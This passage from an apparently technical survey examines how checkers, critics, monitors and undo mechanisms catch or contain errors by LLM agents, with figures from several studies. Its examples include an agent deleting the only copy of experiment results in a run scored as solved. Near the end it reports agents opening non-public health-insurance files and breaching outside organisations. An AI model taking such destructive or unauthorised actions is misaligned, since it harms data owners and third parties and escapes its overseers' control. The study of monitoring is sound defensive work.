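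Stroebl and colleagues tested old models on tasks much simpler than an agent's, so the particular limits they found don't carry over. Their argument still applies, because it depends only on the checker missing some errors and on tasks differing in difficulty. A later paper, *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), studies when to stop an agent's repair loop if the checker is noisy. It cites *ROC-n-reroll* (2026), by Dorner and colleagues, on how a checker's errors affect repeated attempts.

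#### Retries with feedback

Agents usually see the checker's comments when they retry, so the comments can influence the new answer. This may help, but the checker will also reject some correct answers, which the agent may then replace with wrong ones.

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, tested such a loop on agents that do research on the web. Their system, DeepVerifier, summarises the run, compares it with a list of typical failures, and writes up to three questions about the weakest claims. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the task goes back with instructions for another attempt. The loop ends when the judge accepts an answer or the attempts run out.

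With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on the 165 questions of the GAIA development set rose from about 52% to 60.1% after four rounds, then slipped to about 59% by the tenth. Wan and colleagues explain that the loop corrects many wrong answers at first but soon corrects few, while it continues to spoil correct answers at a lower rate. On a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, fell back to 41% after the third and ended at 44%. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The peak also overstates the benefit, because a developer has to choose the number of rounds before knowing which number will work best.

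The gain was smaller than the withholding formula would have predicted. On the web questions in GAIA, the published rates imply that the verifier rejected 30 of 42 wrong answers and 10 of 48 correct ones, so 76% of the accepted answers were correct. If all questions were equally hard, retrying would bring overall accuracy close to 76%, but it peaked at about 63%, probably because the agent could not answer many of the remaining questions, as in the right-hand column of the table.

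### Selecting among complete runs

Best-of-N selection only needs the verifier to rank the runs for one task. It doesn't need a threshold, so the verifier can be too lenient or too strict without affecting the choice. But best-of-N selection can't help when every run is wrong, and it requires N complete runs even when the first was correct.

Kwok and colleagues found that ordinary judges often fail to rank two runs because they give both the same score. Their verifier avoids this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Suppose it rates two runs from 1 to 5. For run A, it gives a score of 5 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.4. For run B, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely score is 5 for both runs, but the expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so the verifier ranks B higher. In the full method, the verifier reads two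 runs side by side and uses a 20-level scale to judge three criteria separately: whether the run meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It repeats each reading eight times and averages all the scores.

Two attempts to speed up a database query illustrate the difference. One agent checked its faster query against the original on the real database. The other checked its query on a copy of the database that it had altered, and the query failed the hidden test. In 100 readings, a judge scoring in whole numbers on a five-level scale preferred the correct run 12 times and tied 88 times. If a coin toss settled the ties, the judge would choose correctly about 56% of the time. Using the expected score instead, it chose correctly 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on a 20-level scale. These results come from one selected pair. Across a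 larger sample of pairs from Terminal-Bench, increasing the number of score levels from one to 20 raised the share of correct choices from 73.1% to 77.5%.

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as N grows, so Kwok and colleagues use a tournament:

1. They arrange the runs in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Each run appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels a preference for either position on average.
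2. They take the k runs with the best results as reference runs.
3. They compare every other run with each reference run, and the reference runs with one another.
4. They select the run with the highest average probability of winning.

The probability that run i beats run j is 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the expected scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. Even the largest possible difference, 1, gives a probability of only 0.73, so one comparison can't settle the outcome.

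In a test with 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task, a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs of runs raised this to 67.4%, while the tournament reached 65.8% with one reference run and 67.1% with nine. The version with one reference run achieved most of the gain using a fifth as many comparisons as the all-pairs method.

#### The gap to perfect selection

The table compares the verifier with a perfect selector, which would pick a correct run whenever the pool contains one. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash on both benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench pool has five GPT-5.5 runs for each task, and the SWE-bench pool has one run from each of three models.

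| Benchmark | Average single run | Run chosen by the verifier | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Kwok and colleagues write that the method recovers a large portion of the possible gain. By these figures, it recovers 38% of that gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. The best of the three models alone solved 76.8% of SWE-bench tasks, so selection added 1.4 points, or seven tasks, and required running two more models. Perfect selection may be a slightly unrealistic target, because a run counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests, and some of those tests are flawed.

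Using a better model to read the runs may close part of the gap. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair and gave the analysis to Gemini for scoring. With one reading, the combination chose correctly in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores and about the same for Gemini alone. Verification also adds computation. Comparing all ten pairs from five runs on three criteria, with eight repetitions, takes 240 readings per task.

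Published scores sometimes mix results from single attempts with the best of several attempts, which assumes perfect selection. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) corrects such a score for Leni, his company's AI business analyst. An earlier report gave 77.6% on GAIA, but it had counted the best of three runs for the easiest questions. The score for single attempts is 75.2%. If a question counts as solved when any stored run solved it, the score is 83.0%, but customers would need a perfect selector to choose among the runs to get that result.

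### Interrupting a run that seems to be failing

Selection and full retries happen only after a run has ended. A critic that predicts failure during the run could save time by making the agent reconsider immediately. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. Using it to intervene during runs reduced one agent's success rate on HotpotQA from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower.

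Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, labelling each step by whether the run eventually succeeded. Agents had 15 steps per task, and the system intervened up to three times per task, when the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.6. With rollback, the system undid the agent's last action and let it choose again. With a warning, the action stood, but the agent received a message that the action might lead to failure. They tested each method with the critic's original probabilities and with calibrated ones, for a total of four variants.

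| Agent and benchmark | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotpotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotpotQA | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, GAIA | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GLM-4.7, GAIA | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
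| GLM-4.7, ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, ALFWorld | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No variant outperformed the agent alone on HotpotQA or GAIA. The GAIA results come from only 30 tasks, but MiniMax's losses are far larger than the uncertainty. On ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, Qwen gained 2.8 points. The other gains there are too small to distinguish from chance.

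#### When interruption helps

Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic. Of the tasks it would fail, interruption rescues a share r, the recovery rate. Of the tasks it would solve, interruption ruins a share d, the disruption rate. The success rate changes by

p·r − (1−p)·d.

This is positive if p·r is greater than d − p·d, so if p(r + d) is greater than d, and therefore if

p > d/(r + d).

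If interruption ruins successes at the same rate as it rescues failures, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

For Qwen on ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r and d in a pilot with 50 tasks. Interruption turned about 12% of failures into successes (r) and about 56% of successes into failures (d). The threshold failure rate is therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The full test on 202 tasks also showed a gain, but a smaller one. At a success rate of 11%, a pilot of 50 tasks contains only five or six successes per repetition, so the estimate of d is rough.

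The condition is true by definition for the data used to calculate r and d. It can predict results only when r and d are estimated from other tasks, as Vasudev and colleagues intended with the pilot. Such counts are also easy to get wrong. For MiniMax on HotpotQA and GAIA combined, their appendix lists 61 rescued and 62 ruined tasks, which would mean almost no change, but the success rates fell by at least 25 points.

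A ruined task does not always show that the critic did harm, because two ordinary runs of the same agent also disagree on some tasks. Based on the figures for pairs of Qwen runs on HotpotQA, a second run without a critic would solve about 11 of the 43 tasks the first run failed and, on average, fail about 11 tasks the first run solved. In the one repetition with published counts, rollback rescued 7 tasks and ruined 11, and chance could account for all 11. A second run without the critic, used as a control, would show how much of r and d comes from the interruption.

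#### How the critic did harm

In every case where intervention turned a success into a failure, the agent would have answered correctly on its own in its first or second step. When asked which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*, for example, the agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered further interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Part of the loss therefore depends on the step limit, and a system that kept the agent's original answer as a fallback might lose much less.

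More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation in place of the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, which was still below the 57.0% it achieved without a critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7% with the same change. A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, predicted failure no better than the small one.

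Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is how an agent responds to corrections, not how accurately the critic predicts failure. Their results only partly support this, because the critic seems to have been much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one repetition with Qwen, the critic intervened three times each on 78 of 100 tasks, although the agent alone had failed only 42. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks the agent had solved alone. Interrupting equally often at random steps gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic.

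The AUROC comes from 1,372 steps in runs on only 21 held-out tasks. It pools early and late steps, so a critic can score well without recognising a good answer at the first step. Vasudev and colleagues don't report a separate AUROC for the first two steps, where the harm arose.

#### Interruption compared with a second run

Better prediction would still have had limited value. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much rollback would add on HotpotQA if the critic interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, and how much perfect selection between two complete runs would add. The text of the paper gives wider ranges than its table of results, which has these figures:

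| Agent | No critic | Perfectly timed rollback | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Rollback rescued 18% of Qwen's failures, while running the task again solved 26%. For MiniMax, the figures were 11% and 31%. Even when a run is certain to fail, starting again therefore seems better than interrupting it, if the developer can allow the extra steps and restore the environment.

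Vasudev and colleagues advise developers to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, to allow no interruption in the first two steps, and to prefer selection when d is greater than r. The advice about selection assumes perfect choices, which real verifiers don't make. Their own critic, choosing between a successful and a failed run, was right on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are too small to show whether it chooses better than chance. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a good verifier would achieve perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the possible gain.

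### Self-correction and outside evidence

A repair loop lets the agent keep its finished work and fix only what the checker flags. In Dastidar's model, the loop removes an error only if the checker flags it and the agent then fixes it, so the recovery rate r is the recall times the fix rate. The loop damages a correct result only if the checker flags it and the agent breaks it while trying to correct it, so the damage rate d is the false-alarm rate times the breakage rate. For an agent with 80% success and a checker with GPT-5.5's recall and false-alarm rate from TRAVERSE, the loop helps only if the fix rate is at least 2.7 times the breakage rate. With Opus's rates, the required ratio is 2.1.

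Leni's loop for spreadsheets has almost no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook with software that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them. LibreOffice then calculates every formula, and a small model trained for the purpose compares the values with the task. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Opus makes a correction, and the loop repeats at most once.

On 397 spreadsheet tasks in the vendor's own evaluation, the small model flagged 8 of 40 wrong workbooks and none of the 357 correct ones. Opus repaired 6 of the 8, which raised the success rate on the full set of 400 tasks from 89.75% to 91.25%. That 1.5-point gain is a small part of the complete system's 11-point lead over Opus alone, most of which came from prompts, tools and other parts of the software. Dastidar also reports that Opus changed its output on 26 tasks during the first pass of the loop. The eight flags don't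 explain that many changes, so the counts may not cover everything the loop did.

When Opus checked its own workbooks instead of having the small model check them, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes this to a model's tendency to justify its own work. However, the small model also had special training, and he notes that he did not test an unrelated large model as the checker. Each condition ran only once, so a difference of four tasks is weak evidence. It is consistent with an earlier finding he cites from Huang and colleagues, that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside information.

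Wan and colleagues provide clearer evidence that outside information helps, because they kept the underlying model the same. Without its lookup step, their verifier caught 6 of 42 wrong answers. An agent that could search but received no specific questions caught 20. It often missed errors because it solved the whole task again and repeated the original mistake. The complete system caught 30, but it also rejected 10 correct answers, compared with 3 for the search agent and none for the verifier without lookup. These rejections matter in a loop that may then change correct answers into wrong ones.

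*Vestrum* (2026), which automatically searches for better software around an agent, reports a similar pattern in the checks it tried. It discarded a check in which the agent used its own tests to grade its finished work against each requirement. With that check, the agent passed two more tasks but began failing others. For a benchmark of agent memory, the search kept a check that compares each entry in the agent's notebook with the source text and a log of the agent's actions.

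## Errors found after the action has been taken

Retrying a run or choosing among several runs works well when a failed run does no lasting harm. If an agent deletes files, sends messages or spends money, the value of a check also depends on when it happens.

### Three moments for a check

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a software project. The disk fills up, and the agent writes a command to delete a large directory that holds the only copy of an experiment's results. Rahman and colleagues found a similar run, which the benchmark scored as solved.

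| Moment | What a checker can know | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has written the command | The command, the run so far and the directory's contents | The deletion |
| The command has run | Also that the files are gone | Further damage, such as new files overwriting the deleted data |
| The run has ended | Also the final reply and the end state | Delivery of the result, and decisions that rely on it |

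Checking after an action provides more evidence of its effects but leaves fewer ways to correct an error. Once an agent has deleted files, for example, they can be restored only from a copy. Checking before execution can prevent the deletion, but it requires predicting what the command will do, and each false alarm delays a correct action or takes up someone's time.

### Before the action runs

Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, limit the number of checks by having a person list the critical actions in advance, such as clicking "Buy Now" in a web shop. When the agent is about to take one, their method, InferAct, asks a language model up to three questions:

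1. Judging by its actions and observations, what task does the agent seem to be doing?
2. Would completing that task fulfil the user's request?
3. If not, is the agent at least making progress towards the request?

InferAct alerts the user if the answers to the second and third questions are both no. In one example, a user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and the agent was about to buy shades that can be cut to size. An ordinary judge accepted the purchase. InferAct inferred that the agent was looking for a shade "that can be custom cut to size", found that this did not fulfil the request, and raised an alarm.

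Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on shopping, household tasks and HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent and four models as detectors. InferAct had the best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct runs, in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and detector. They claim the same result for the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all alarm thresholds, but in their table InferAct is ahead in only eight.

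According to the published figures, about 74% of InferAct's alarms in the web shop were correct when Llama 3 70B was the detector. Raising an alarm at every purchase would have been correct about 70% of the time, because the agent completed only 30% of shopping tasks. InferAct improved more on that baseline in household tasks, where about two-thirds of its alarms were correct even though the agent usually succeeded. When GPT-4 Turbo was the detector, it sometimes raised false alarms by adding requirements that the task did not include. For example, after the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo raised an alarm because the apple might have needed slicing first.

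To measure the effect on human reviewers, the researchers limited review to half of the tasks and counted false alarms towards this quota first. GPT-4 Turbo acted as the reviewer and had the right answers, and the agent could try again up to three times. With written feedback, the agent's success rate in the shop rose from 30.0% to 47.7%, compared with 57.0% when the reviewer checked every task. On average, InferAct came within 7.1 points of full review with written feedback. The 3.5-point gap that Fang and colleagues emphasise is for feedback that only told the agent whether it was right or wrong.

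In a small test on 30 tasks with high-risk operations, including the deletion command `rm -rf`, InferAct made nine errors and an ordinary judge made 19. InferAct might still approve the deletion in our example. It accepts a run if the task it infers covers the user's request, so buying a grey bench counts as fulfilling a request for a bench. By the same rule, building the project and deleting a directory counts as fulfilling a request to build the project.

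#### Learning from earlier runs

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, use records of earlier runs to predict whether a proposed action is a mistake. They build a graph in which each distinct action is a node. A link joins two actions if one followed the other, and stores an average of the observations between them. The current run is another node, linked to all its actions, including the proposed one.

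A graph neural network, which updates each node with information from its neighbours, then assigns the proposed action one of six labels: no error, illegal, repeated, aimed at the wrong target, missing a precondition, or valid but unnecessary. If the network predicts an error with at least 0.6 confidence, the agent receives a warning with an explanation and three examples of similar failures. The agent can make up to three attempts at each step.

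Across four benchmarks and three agent models, the network chose the right label for 62% to 93% of actions. The highest figure, 92.75% on the travel-planning benchmark TravelPlanner, is almost the same as the 92.71% it would have scored by always choosing "no error". The network did clearly better than always choosing the most common label on ALFWorld, where it was right 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 38% to 54% for that strategy. On three of the benchmarks, the examples of correct actions came from expert runs, so the results don't show how often the method would flag an agent's own correct actions.

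Zheng and colleagues report that the warnings improved the pass rate by an average of 14.69%. Their detailed results show an average gain of 9.8 percentage points across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. More than a third of that gain comes from Gemma 3 on TravelPlanner, where the pass rate rose from 55% to 97%. The pass rate on TravelPlanner measures only whether the agent delivered a plan.

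Much of that gain may come from making the agent reconsider rather than from correct diagnosis. When GPT-4o acted as the detector for the same agent and benchmark, its warnings raised the pass rate to 92.7%, even though it chose the right label for only 8% of actions. A control with random warnings could test this explanation. Warnings can also lower the pass rate. For GPT-4o-mini on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, all four alternative detectors lowered it from 77.3% to between 67.3% and 71.4%, while the graph method raised it to 94.4%.

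None of the six labels covers harm outside the task, so the network may accept the deletion, as may a verifier trained on Rahman and colleagues' labels.

### While the run continues

A verifier that scores a run after every step can raise a false alarm at any of them. If each step of a correct run had an independent 5% chance of triggering one, 64% of correct 20-step runs would trigger at least one. Scores within a run usually depend on each other, which tends to reduce this figure, but it can't fall below 5%.

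Even calibrated scores can lead a developer to stop many runs that would have succeeded. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a verifier correctly assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. A developer who stops every run with a chance below 1% loses about half of the runs that would have succeeded, although they might expect to lose at most 1%. The low-scoring group is so large that it contains about half of all the successes.

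Their method, E-valuator, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. After each step it calculates

M = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) / P(scores so far, if the run will succeed).

Suppose a verifier gives each step a low or a high score, independently of the other steps. Low scores make up 60% of the scores in failing runs and 20% in successful ones. M starts at 1. A low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In a successful run, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

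M therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, he could stop on reaching 20 and make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. An alarm set to go off when M reaches 20 will therefore do so in at most 5% of successful runs, however many steps they have. In a failing run, M tends to grow, and three low scores at the start bring it to 27.

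#### What the guarantee assumes

A developer doesn't know the true probabilities, so E-valuator estimates M from labeled runs. Errors in the estimate can break the 5% limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest M that each reached, and use these values to set the threshold. This guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the threshold will flag at most a share α of future successful runs.

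Setting the threshold requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. For an overall limit of 5%, the settings used are α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which require at least 116 runs. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

The guarantee also requires correct labels, and new runs must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A new agent model or a different mix of tasks can break the same-distribution condition. The guarantee sets no minimum recall, since a test that never raises an alarm also satisfies it.

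#### Results on six datasets

The researchers tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, using a fifth of the data for calibration. The table shows the results on HotpotQA at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M with a theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
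| Verifier's scores with a threshold set from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator had the highest recall of the methods that stayed within the limit. At these rates, if an agent failed a fifth of its tasks, about six in ten alarms would still be false. In one setting on the MATH dataset, stopping flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

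These tests count a run as successful if its final answer is correct. If a developer applied this definition to the build task, a run that deleted the directory and finished the build would count as a success. The guarantee would then limit alarms on runs that the developer needs to catch.

### Undo, damage confinement and delayed commitment

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX* that people check an agent's actions after they have run, because a result is often easier to judge than the code that will produce it. Their software limits the risk by undoing unwanted actions where possible. For actions it can't undo, it relies on damage confinement, which restricts in advance what the agent can reach.

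GoEX has two ways to undo an action. In the first, a language model writes a second command to reverse the original one, and GoEX can test both commands on a copy of the directory or a small mock database. In the second, GoEX preserves the earlier state, using the version-control system Git for directories and keeping database changes in an open transaction until the user confirms them. Keeping the transaction open makes the undo reliable, but other users of the database may have to wait.

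No command can reverse the deletion in our example unless a copy of the directory exists. GoEX could restore the directory from Git if it had saved a version first, but a copy on the same disk would take up space that the deletion was meant to free.

For actions that can't be undone, GoEX gives the agent credentials only for the services named in the user's request. If the user asks it to send a Slack message, the agent gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank, though it could still send the wrong message.

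Researchers have since built several systems that restore more of an agent's work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two that borrow from database transactions. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions so that an "Undo Agent" can revert them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them.

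*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an earlier conversation by removing turns from the prompt doesn't undo a file write or an outgoing request. It also reports that intermediate results from an abandoned attempt can remain stored on the server that runs the model. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these results changed a later decision even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Earlier work it cites found that holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

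Systems that can roll back an agent's actions are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that rollback of external effects, such as payments and deletions, is even rarer.

### Messages, disclosed data and payments

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A private directory with a good backup can meet all three. Sent messages and disclosed data can't meet the third, because deleting them doesn't remove what the recipient has read. A refund can compensate for a payment but may leave other consequences, such as a delay.

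*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies a similar distinction during a run. Its design holds reversible changes in a buffer, then commits them or rolls them back. Emails, public posts and blockchain transactions go through a separate procedure because the system can't reverse them on its own.

Even a successful undo can erase changes that other people made after the agent acted. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that someone else had made since the agent's change. A method that merged the versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, removing a database table that an agent created can erase a row that another user has since added. The database then looks as it did before the agent acted, so a comparison with the original state would miss the loss.

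One way to use such distinctions is to ask for approval only before actions whose effects can't be fully undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 tools outside the lowest class, 115 were in the highest, which includes any tool meant to send content to outsiders. These labels are tentative. They were drafted with AI assistance, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the original labels.

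They then applied their approval rule to recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, it would have required approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data would have done so in 18. The other 11 depended on treating web access as a possible way to leak data. The replay doesn't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

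### When discovery takes weeks or months

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. Restoring the portal to its earlier state could not have undone the access, because opening a file can disclose its contents without changing the portal.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, at least three months earlier. Detection may have taken less time than that, because a company can discover a breach some time before disclosing it.

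In both cases, the agents had reached other organisations' systems, which a developer can't restore without the owners' help. Delay can also make a reversible action irreversible. If nobody noticed for six weeks that the directory had been deleted, a backup kept for only 30 days would be gone.
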